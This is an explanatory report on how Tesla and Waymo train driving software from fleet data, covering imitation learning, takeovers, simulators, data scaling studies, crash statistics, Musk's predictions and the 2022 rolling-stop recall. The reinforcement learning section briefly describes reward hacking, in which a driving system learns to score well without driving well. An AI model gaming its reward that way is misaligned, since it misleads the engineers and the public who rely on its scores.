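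Another difficulty is that a network can match a driver's choice to turn left but never the exact angle of the steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs stable systems in which a simple imitator's error still grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each step enlarges a deviation by 5%, one centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

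Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this problem, such as committing to several actions at a time or using suitably randomized policies. Plain imitation also works if the expert's recordings are varied enough. A large fleet may have an advantage here because ordinary drivers constantly drift and correct themselves, so their recordings show how to recover from small errors.

### What a takeover teaches

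Standard DAgger is awkward in a real car because the expert has to keep giving steering commands while the learner is also driving. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that constant switching between the two can make the system oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. The variant HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

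A customer supervising Tesla's software does much the same thing. The software's driving puts the car in difficult situations, and the driver shows how to get out of some of them. Recordings of human driving lack these examples, but drivers intervene to stay safe or save time, not to produce good training data.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 11,162 takeovers by drivers of cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Many drivers intervene too late. If the car heads towards a street cleaner for five seconds before the driver grabs the wheel and swerves, a network that imitates the whole recording learns to head for the cleaner and swerve at the last moment. Other drivers take over when the software's plan was fine, which can teach the network to avoid a reasonable manoeuvre. Once the driver has taken over, nobody can observe what the car would have done.

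To address this, the team changed the training target for the six seconds before each takeover. It generated alternatives to the recorded path by moving the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps and by varying the model's own plans. A second network, trained on normal driving and on the takeovers, scored them all. If the best alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it became the new target.

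In simulations of real scenes, the deployed model succeeded 70.87% of the time. Directly imitating the takeover recordings raised this to 75.30%, and using the corrected targets raised it to 81.60%. Direct imitation removed about 15% of the failures, and the corrected targets removed about 37%. Both methods used the same takeovers, so more than half of the full gain came from correcting the targets. Road tests could give different results, particularly since the scoring network can make mistakes.

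*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) treats the moments before a takeover differently. No expert action exists for that period, so the model uses those moments only to learn to describe the situation in words. It learns driving actions from what the expert did after taking over.

Neither method helps with mistakes that drivers fail to notice. If a car passes too close to a cyclist while the driver is looking at a phone, the log contains no takeover and the drive looks like a success.

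### Tesla's simulator

Simulation lets a network learn from its mistakes without endangering anyone. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained driving software for the company comma.ai in simulators built from real driving data. This exposed the software to the results of its own actions, and comma.ai then used it in a real driver-assistance system.

Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of Tesla's work, because a network can get excellent results in open-loop tests, which compare its output with recorded driving, and still drive poorly. Tesla therefore trained a second network to simulate the world. Given a situation and an action, it generates video of what all eight cameras would see next. In a closed-loop test, the driving network chooses an action, the simulator generates the resulting video, and the driving network responds to that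 video, so each action affects the situations it faces later.

Both networks can learn from the same recordings, but the simulator depends less on the driving being good. A clumsy lane change is a poor example to imitate, but the simulator can still learn from it what happens after such a move.

In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described a car that came too close to someone walking a dog at night, so the driver took over. Tesla recreated the scene in its simulator and tested newer software, which gave the person more room. Using a takeover as a test avoids the problem of late corrections because the new software doesn't have to copy what the driver did. Engineers can also alter a recorded scene, for example by making a car in the next lane cut in.

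Tesla also uses reinforcement learning. According to release notes published by Teslarati, version 14.3, which came out in 2026, included an upgraded reinforcement learning stage, new rewards for proactive safety, and training on difficult traffic-light examples from the fleet.

Reinforcement learning requires Tesla to specify some of the value judgments that it didn't have to specify when training by imitation. A reward for avoiding collisions alone would favour a car that stays parked, so designers also have to reward progress and comfort and decide how much weight to give each. If they get the reward wrong, the system can learn to score well without driving well, which is known as reward hacking.

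It is hard to tell how much of Tesla's progress comes from fleet data. Elluswamy said that the first version shipped in China had not trained on any Chinese data, which suggests that much of what the network had learned elsewhere carried over. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that version 15, released to its first customers in November 2026, has a new vision component trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla credits this component with a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, though *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) notes that the company gave no baseline. Whatever the size of the improvement, some of it came from data that Tesla's fleet did not collect.

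### Waymo's cycle

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a much smaller fleet, but its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the driving software in a simulator, using rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, a system called the Critic reviews the fleet's driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better behaviour for those situations, trains the software on it and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version only after a safety review.

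Waymo can see how each situation on a driverless trip ends, because no human cuts it short by taking over. But the company also loses the main benefit of a takeover, which is that a human demonstrates a better action, so it has to generate the improved behaviour itself. It once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover.

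Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that supervised driving is no substitute for fully autonomous driving, because human supervisors may smooth over difficult situations without realizing it. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but it fits the theory, since a driver who takes over early keeps the software out of the situations DAgger is designed to collect.

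The Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation, so engineers can concentrate on the most complicated cases. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving software would be evaluating itself. Some of that risk remains because the driving software, the simulator and the Critic are all built from the same model. If that model interprets a certain kind of hand signal incorrectly, all three may miss the error. Feedback from riders and residents provides a more independent check.

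Waymo's simulator also draws on data from outside the fleet. Waymo (2026) built the latest version on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large video collection, so that the simulator can show things its cars have never encountered, such as tornadoes and elephants. This helps make up for the rarity of such events, but Waymo has little or no real driving data to check the accuracy of those scenes.

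Waymo and Tesla disagree about how far to trust a single network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive warned that even the best models hallucinate and that a car gets no second try. Waymo therefore has a separate system in the car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Besides driving, Tesla's network can report the objects and traffic lights it detects, which engineers use for debugging. The two companies' training methods differ less than this disagreement suggests, since Waymo, like Tesla, uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust the whole model, including the parts that process sensor data.

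## Studies of how driving models improve with more data

Tesla left nearly all of its fleet's driving out of its training data, which makes sense if one more ordinary hour is worth very little. Several companies have measured what extra driving is worth by training similar models on larger and larger datasets. The error usually falls roughly as a power law,

error = *a* × *D*^(−*b*),

where *D* is the amount of data and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *b* sets how fast the error falls. If *b* is 0.1, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, which is a cut of about 21%. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 21%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.1), or about 1,000 times the data.

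The robotaxi company Cruise found a similar result. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 120 million examples of human driving. The models' loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to the driver's actual next move, fell as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.102. The researchers estimated that lowering the loss by another 10% would take 350 million more examples, and lowering it by 20% about 1.4 billion more.

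Driving can improve a lot with more data even when the exponent is small. Between 2.2 million and 120 million examples, the loss on the fitted curve falls by only about a third, but the share of planned paths that ran into another road user fell by 80%. Most of that drop came from the first increase in data, of nearly tenfold, which removed 73% of these collisions. The next increase, of nearly sixfold, removed 27% of the remainder.

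### Floors under the error

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based model at the chipmaker NVIDIA on datasets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured the distance between the model's predicted position three seconds ahead and the place the driver actually reached. The exponent was about 0.4, which looks far better than Cruise's, but it applies only to the part of the error above a floor:

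error = floor + *a* × *D*^(−*b*).

If the error at 16 hours is set to 1, the floor is 0.54 and the error at 8,192 hours is about 0.58, so even unlimited data would remove only about 7% of the remaining error. Naumann and colleagues calculated that a 1% improvement would need about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000, and a 5% improvement 273,000. These figures may be optimistic, because a curve fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that the error reached at 8,192 hours would need only 4,793.

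The floor depends partly on the model. A larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller one.

How much a driving model improves with more data may also depend on what it learns to predict. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared models that learned only the driver's actions with models that also learned to predict camera images. With one architecture, going from 700,000 to 70 million frames cut the action-only model's error by 4% and the image-predicting model's by 34%. With a second architecture, both improved by just over 20%, so predicting images does not always help a model gain more from extra data.

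Waymo's study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), examined how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. The researchers trained 84 models on about 500,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The loss fell as a power law in computing, again with signs of a floor. They concluded that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. The 1.5 is a ratio of exponents, so with 100 times the computing, the best model would be about 18 times as large and train on about eight times the data.

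Waymo's best models were about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same amount of computing power. The team suspects this is because most driving is alike, so a model must train on a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

### When the model has to drive

The results above come from open-loop tests. Closed-loop tests, where the model does the driving, gave less consistent answers.

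Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo let their models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a failure when the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing grew, although the team cautions that the range of computing they tested was too narrow to establish a power law.

NVIDIA tested its model on two simulated highways with little traffic. The average distance the model drove before leaving the road rose as the training data grew to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. A further 32-fold increase in data kept reducing the open-loop error but did not increase this distance.

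Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained driving models at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto on up to 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours of driving. Open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so ten times the data cut it by 35%. In 100 closed-loop scenes, scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations (roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours).

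| Study | What grew | What the model receives | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues (Waymo) | Model and data together | Positions of road users, lanes and traffic lights | Failures kept falling |
| Naumann and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Mainly data | Camera images | No gain after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues (Li Auto) | Data | Camera images and laser scans | Safety gains slowed, navigation kept improving |

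### Why the closed-loop results differ

Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because NVIDIA's results plateaued at a small fraction of its data. Waymo enlarged its model along with the data, so its result doesn't show that more data alone would have reduced failures.

The simulators also posed different problems. Waymo's model takes a list of objects and lanes as input, which is much the same in a simulator as on the road. NVIDIA's model was trained on real camera images but tested on rendered ones. Naumann and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of this difference by altering the training images, and also tried a larger planning component, but neither changed the plateau.

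They suspect that part of the cause is that small errors compound in imitation learning, which thousands of extra hours of competent driving do little to correct. This explanation seems likely, since lane-keeping was the main challenge in the test.

The studies also define failure differently. NVIDIA counted only leaving the road, while Waymo's definition includes driving much faster or slower than the human did. Waymo's closed-loop score therefore partly measures imitation, as the open-loop score does. A model that copied human speeds more closely would score better on Waymo's measure even if it were no better at staying on the road.

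The type of planner is the only difference that researchers have tested separately. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compared two planners on the same data in the same simulator. One gives a single best estimate of the path and speed. If half the drivers in the data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, such a planner may steer down the middle. The other is a diffusion planner, which learns the range of plausible plans and picks one. The single-estimate planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest dataset.

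This could explain some of the slowdown at Li Auto, whose model also learned by a form of averaging, and some of the success at Waymo, whose model samples many possible paths. It explains NVIDIA's plateau less well, because keeping to a lane on a quiet highway involves few such choices.

Holtz and colleagues also showed that an open-loop score can miss a large improvement in driving. Passing a coarser summary of the scene to the planner raised its success rate from 36% to 57% of test routes, while its open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. With the more detailed summary, the planner had apparently learned to react to irrelevant landmarks, which can cause a crash but hardly affects the average error.

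### The car it is about to hit

A closed-loop score can also hide problems. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving models on up to about 80,000 short scenes. The imitation model's scores approached a plateau after about 20,000. The researchers then tested whether a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to predict where nearby cars would be one to four seconds later.

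With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at singling out the nearby ones that were getting closer. Before a collision, information about the other car stood out clearly only in the last second, usually too late to avoid it. A model trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator had far fewer collisions, but in those it did have, the information stood out just as late.

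The models also relied partly on irrelevant cues. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier, the models went off the road more often. This effect shrank with more data but did not disappear.

The researchers also edited the internal predictions. Across three models, this changed the planned path in 113 of 181 cases, and correcting a wrong prediction often produced a safer plan. Better prediction of other cars therefore seems to be one way to get past the plateau, though the researchers read these plans from inside the models, and the cars did not drive them.

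### What rare scenes are worth

Zheng and colleagues responded to the slowdown by changing the mix of data instead of the amount. A dataset of 2 million demonstrations had only 643 examples of one difficult scenario, joining a main road from a side road. When they raised this to 2,569 while keeping the total constant, the error in that scenario fell by about 25%. In a second scenario, increasing the examples from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by 33%.

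By the same study's power law, cutting the average error by 25% would take about 4.6 times as much data, or 7 million extra demonstrations instead of 1,900. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1,900 examples help mainly with one kind of scene. Quadrupling the examples of a rare scene reduced its error about as much as quadrupling the whole dataset would reduce the average, but it takes far fewer new examples because the dataset contains so few of that scene. The team measured these gains open-loop, so it is still unclear how much they would improve closed-loop safety.

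Developers may not need to collect examples of every rare scene. Zheng and colleagues left two scenarios out of the training data, including steering around an obstacle on a highway. As the rest of the data grew, the model's errors in these scenarios fell quickly towards the level in similar scenes it had trained on. In the highway case, it had apparently combined what it learned from highway driving with what it learned from avoiding obstacles at low speed.

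A company also has to work out which scenes are worth adding. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimated this with small trial runs. They grouped clips by city, measured how quickly each city's clips improved the model, and repeatedly added a clip from the city with the largest expected gain. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first. Clips from Pittsburgh helped more steadily and later made up most of the selection, while clips from Las Vegas soon stopped helping.

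With 1,000 clips chosen this way, the model scored 81.7 out of 100 on driving, compared with 80.4 with 4,000 random clips. The method matched random selection with up to 82% fewer added clips, although the trial runs also use some computing. The reduction was smaller, at 60 to 70%, on a dataset that people had already curated.

Choosing the clips about which the model was most uncertain gave a score of only 73.5 with 4,000 clips, well below random choice. One possible reason is that a model can be uncertain about a clip because the clip is odd or noisy, and training on such clips may improve the model little. Choosing the clips on which the model drove worst worked well up to about 800 clips and then fell behind.

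Ordinary miles therefore soon become almost useless as training examples, but a company's fleet still has to drive them to find the rare scenes. At the rate in Li Auto's data, finding another 1,900 examples of the side-road scenario would take about 45,000 hours of driving. A thousand cars driving an hour a day would need 45 days, and 100,000 cars would need less than half a day. Either is fast enough, so the company's ability to recognize the scenes, for instance with triggers like Tesla's, matters more than the size of its fleet. For a scene 1,000 times rarer, the smaller fleet would need over 120 years and the larger one about 15 months. Fleet size therefore matters most for the rarest events, much as more users helped search engines most with rare searches.

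A car also records the road users around it. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their model learned about as much from ten miles of observing other road users as from two or three miles of demonstrations by the recording car's own driver. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

### What simulators leave out

A simulator can show that one version drives better than another under the same conditions, but it is a poor way to estimate how often either would crash on the road, because the tests are short. Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles from 10,000 scenes of nine seconds each, a total of 25 hours of driving. Most people drive for much longer than that without a crash, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence about serious accidents.

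Other road users are also hard to simulate. In Waymo's simulator, some repeat recorded movements, so they cannot react if the car does something new. The rest are models trained to imitate people, whose reactions may be least reliable in unusual situations, where they have little data to learn from. Jeon and colleagues had to leave out scenes with traffic lights altogether because their simulator could not handle them.

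Cruise put a small version of DriveGPT in a real car, which steered around double-parked vehicles in dense traffic. This was a demonstration, and Huang and colleagues gave no failure rate. None of these studies measured how the failure rate on real roads changed as the training data grew.

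## The road record of Tesla and Waymo

The plainest test of what a company has learned is whether its cars can drive on real roads with nobody ready to take over. Waymo is well ahead on this test, although Tesla has far more driving to learn from. Tesla says its American customers drive over three million cars by hand for more than 30 billion miles a year. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, a distance Tesla's customers cover in about three days at that rate.

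### Tesla's expansion in 2026

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. In January 2026 it began giving rides without that employee, who at first followed in another car. Tesla later replaced that car with occasional remote control, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). Electrek (2026) reported that in March only one unsupervised car was operating at a time.

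Tesla's reported mileage then grew very fast. It announced 380,000 unsupervised miles on 22 July, 1 million on 3 September and 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether the last figure included supervised rides.

The mileage figures suggest that most of the distance was driverless. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report gave a total of 3.1 million miles (4.99 million kilometres) by 18 October, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief. *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026) reported that Tesla's mileage counter was then rising by about 81,000 miles a day, and by early December by about 230,000. If the daily distance rose steadily in between, the fleet added about 7 million miles, bringing the total to about 10 million.

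Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). That month, after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week, Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that the 406,000 miles used for Waymo in the comparison was a weekly average from the spring. Nationally, Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, while Tesla's best week until then was 558,000. Tesla's December pace works out at 1.6 million miles a week, or about 40% of Waymo's spring average.

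### Musk's predictions since 2019

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First robotaxis in June 2025, about 1,300 by December 2026 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of full autonomy complete that year | Owners still had to supervise the software in December 2026 |
| January 2022 | Full Self-Driving safer than a human that year | Same |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Paid rides still had an employee aboard at the end of 2025 |
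| December 2025 | No safety monitors in Austin within three weeks | First rides without one on 22 January 2026, one car at a time in March |

Electrek reported the three-week promise. In January 2026 Musk went further and called self-driving "essentially a solved problem", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

The early predictions were wrong by at least five years. A lack of recorded driving was probably not the reason, because Tesla had been collecting recordings since 2015, though it used them mostly to improve perception until it adopted the end-to-end design. Later predictions have missed by less, but they also promised less. Musk's pay package now includes a target of a million robotaxis, and Tesla has about a thousand.

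### How many miles a safety claim needs

Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and prove little. Suppose they happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is exp(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3/*n*.

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show that it is no worse than this, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 250 million miles (3/0.000000012) without a death. Ten million miles without a death would only show that its rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, 25 times the human rate.

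Counting less serious events gives an answer much sooner. The first three rates below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the areas where it operates, and the last is the national rate.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
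| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would be involved in an average of 1.5 deaths per 250 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. After one death, the company would need about 395 million miles to support the same claim.

Learning from deployment makes this worse, because the calculation only holds if the driver stays the same. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo needs 64 weeks to drive 250 million miles, and it updates its software during that time. A company that keeps improving its cars can't wait for proof about each version, so it has to pool results from several versions and assume that the newest is at least as safe as the older ones.

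### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The best evidence comes from Waymo, whose researchers have published their methods and earlier results in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same types of road in the same counties, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Outsiders can check the crash counts against reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

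Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any injury and crashes in which an airbag deployed were each 82% less common. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they don't show how Waymo compares on deaths alone, because Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes.

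The exact percentages depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below that of human drivers in San Francisco and 65% below in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities were similar, but the human benchmark is almost three times as high in San Francisco. Compared with the Los Angeles benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate would still be 73% lower.

Empty cars may also make Waymo's injury figures look better. Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A crash can't injure anyone inside an empty car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Empty cars should affect the airbag figures less, because those include any crash in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved.

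An outside study found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. These figures include minor crashes, which Waymo seems to have reduced less than serious ones.

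The results apply to the conditions Waymo chose. Its cars have driven in cities with little snow, and Quartz (2026) noted that they use only pre-mapped urban roads. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows what would happen if the cars replaced average drivers, but not how the cars compare with sober, attentive drivers.

### Tesla's safety reports

Tesla's October robotaxi report is encouraging but much harder to assess. According to DoNews, it listed no injuries and no airbag deployments, compared with nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments for human drivers over the same distance. If the expected number of airbag deployments were four, the chance of having none would be about 2%.

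A Tesla critic's count of NHTSA reports includes a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital, which conflicts with the claim of no injuries (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). The two sources may define injuries or driverless operation differently. One injury crash would still be far fewer than nine, but that figure may be too high for Tesla's conditions, because the service ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

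Tesla's reports on Full Self-Driving in customers' cars cover much more driving, but their results reflect the skill of both the software and the human supervising it. O'Kane (2025) reported in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* that Tesla claimed about 5 million miles per major collision. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments among Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026. If Tesla's claimed rate still held, those crashes would imply nearly 5 billion supervised miles.

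Tesla considers its own manually driven cars the fairest comparison, since they have the same sensors and the same reporting system. But where people choose to use the software still affects the results. Suppose drivers crash once per 4 million miles on easy roads and once per million on hard ones, whether the software is on or off. If 90% of software miles but only 50% of manual miles are on easy roads, the software will appear to cut crashes by 48% even though it has no effect. Tesla reports highway and city driving separately, which helps, but some city streets are much harder than others. Drivers may also switch the software off when the weather turns bad or the software performs poorly.

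Motorhead argues that the software has become less safe, because airbag crashes rose 186% on city streets and 160% on highways in a year. These percentages compare crash counts, so whether they show a decline in safety depends on how much mileage grew.

### Crash reports and volunteers' logs

NHTSA requires companies to report even very minor crashes of automated cars, which makes its data useful but easy to misread. Fortune (2026) compared Tesla's first 14 robotaxi crashes, over an estimated 800,000 miles, with one crash per 500,000 miles for the average American. By that comparison, Tesla's crash rate was about eight times the human rate.

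That comparison mixes two units. The human figure is roughly crashes per vehicle mile, while the Tesla figure is vehicles in crashes per mile, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Calculated the same way as Tesla's, the human rate is about one per 300,000 miles, or very roughly one per 140,000 after allowing for crashes that people don't report to the police. Tesla's rate of one per 57,000 miles is then about two and a half times the human rate, not eight times.

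Even that comparison includes trivial collisions. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. On the other hand, every Tesla in that early sample had an employee aboard who could prevent crashes.

Tesla's driverless record is still small. Motorhead counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one per 80,000 miles. In July, Tesla's AI chief told investors that there were "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla was reporting about three driverless crashes a month at the time.

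In five of Tesla's crash reports since its robotaxi service began, a remote operator was steering instead of the driving software, usually after the car had stopped or could not continue. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a remote driver.

The weakest evidence comes from a tracker in which volunteers log problems as they use Full Self-Driving. Fortune (2025) reported a July 2025 figure of about 340 miles per critical disengagement, meaning a takeover that the volunteer considered necessary for safety. At that rate, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would face one about every ten days. Volunteers compete for weekly recognition, may seek out difficult roads, and have to guess what the car would have done if they had not taken over. Their logs can show a large change between versions, but not how often the car would crash if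 no one took over.

### The march of nines

Karpathy, who left Tesla in 2022, described the company's slow progress as a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine cuts failures tenfold and, in Karpathy's experience, takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

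Under the power laws from the driving studies, each tenfold cut in failures would need many times more data than the last. Equal work for each nine of reliability is therefore plausible only if engineers keep finding better models, rewards and ways to choose data, as well as collecting more miles.

Waymo has the best trend data. In its first 71.1 million driverless miles, its cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million miles there were about 45, or 0.22 per million. The rate fell by a factor of 2.1, which is about a third of a nine, and the drop is too large to be chance. Changes in the mix of cities or in how Waymo classifies crashes could explain part of the drop.

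Crash figures may also understate how much the software improved. Of the 79 airbag crashes in the full record, 34 were front-to-rear collisions and 19 were secondary crashes, in which an earlier collision led to another. Waymo's cars seldom hit the car in front, so many of these crashes probably began with someone else's mistake, and better software can avoid only some of them.

Tesla's driverless cars had nine reported crashes in roughly their first half-million miles and 15 in the next 1.5 million. The rate fell from about one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 100,000, but with so few crashes the improvement could be luck. Tesla also claims a 25-fold cut in critical interventions for version 15, which, if accurate, would be 1.4 nines in a single release. These figures show continued improvement, but they can't be used to test whether each nine takes the same effort, because none comes with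 a measure of the work behind it.

Karpathy's idea helps explain the sudden expansion. Suppose a company won't remove the supervisor until its cars have at most one dangerous failure per million miles. Two tenfold improvements, from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 100,000, would bring no driverless service. A third would allow hundreds of cars. Steady progress would then look like years of failure followed by a breakthrough. From July to December 2026, Tesla's total driverless mileage grew 26-fold, which mostly reflects how many cars the company was willing to run.

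### Why the comparison can't isolate the data

For years, fleet data probably wasn't enough. Tesla had more of it throughout, yet Waymo was running over 2,500 driverless cars when Tesla was running one at a time. It is reasonable to think the data is now helping. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's robotaxis took less than 18 months. But Tesla had spent a decade developing driving software before those 18 months began, and it started them with better AI methods and chips than Waymo had in its early years.

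Both conclusions could be true if large amounts of driving data became useful only once Tesla had the networks, simulators and computing power to learn from them. The road record can't confirm this, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses other sensors, arguing that cameras aren't enough. Waymo's detailed maps give its cars information that Tesla's software has to work out as it drives.

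The companies also chose different places and levels of risk. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. The date of the first driverless ride is a poor measure of skill, because a cautious company may keep supervisors aboard after it could safely remove them, and a less cautious one may remove them too early. Comparing the two fleets only in Austin controls for the city but not for the other differences between them.

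To measure the value of fleet data, a company would have to train the same model on a tenth of its data and on all of it, then compare the two versions in the same cars on the same routes. It could count interventions by trained supervisors, since waiting for enough serious crashes would take too long.

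## Copied human driving habits and Tesla's 2022 rolling-stop recall

A car that learns purely by imitation will pick up people's habits, including the illegal ones. Tesla's 2022 recall was over "rolling stops", in which a car slows down at a stop sign but doesn't stop. Tesla had built the rolling stop on purpose, so the recall is not a clean case of a network learning a bad habit.

### A function that Tesla designed

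Tesla's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent an update to a limited group of customers who were testing Full Self-Driving. It let their cars pass through all-way stops, where every road entering the intersection has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without first coming to a complete stop. Seven conditions had to hold:

1. The function was switched on in the car's Full Self-Driving settings.
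2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car stopped completely. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall the 53,822 cars with the software and disable the function through an update, starting in early February. It knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with rolling stops.

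A network could learn from recordings of human drivers to roll through quiet intersections, but it would not learn a menu setting or an exact limit of 5.6 mph. Those details suggest that engineers wrote the rules, presumably with human driving habits in mind, although Tesla gave no reason in the filing. The filing is therefore evidence against imitation learning as a cause of the recall.

### What version 12 learned from drivers

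A better example came in August 2023, when Musk and Elluswamy demonstrated version 12, which Tesla had trained end to end on human driving. Musk said the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. According to Kothari, the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it, but that training evidently hadn't fully worked yet.

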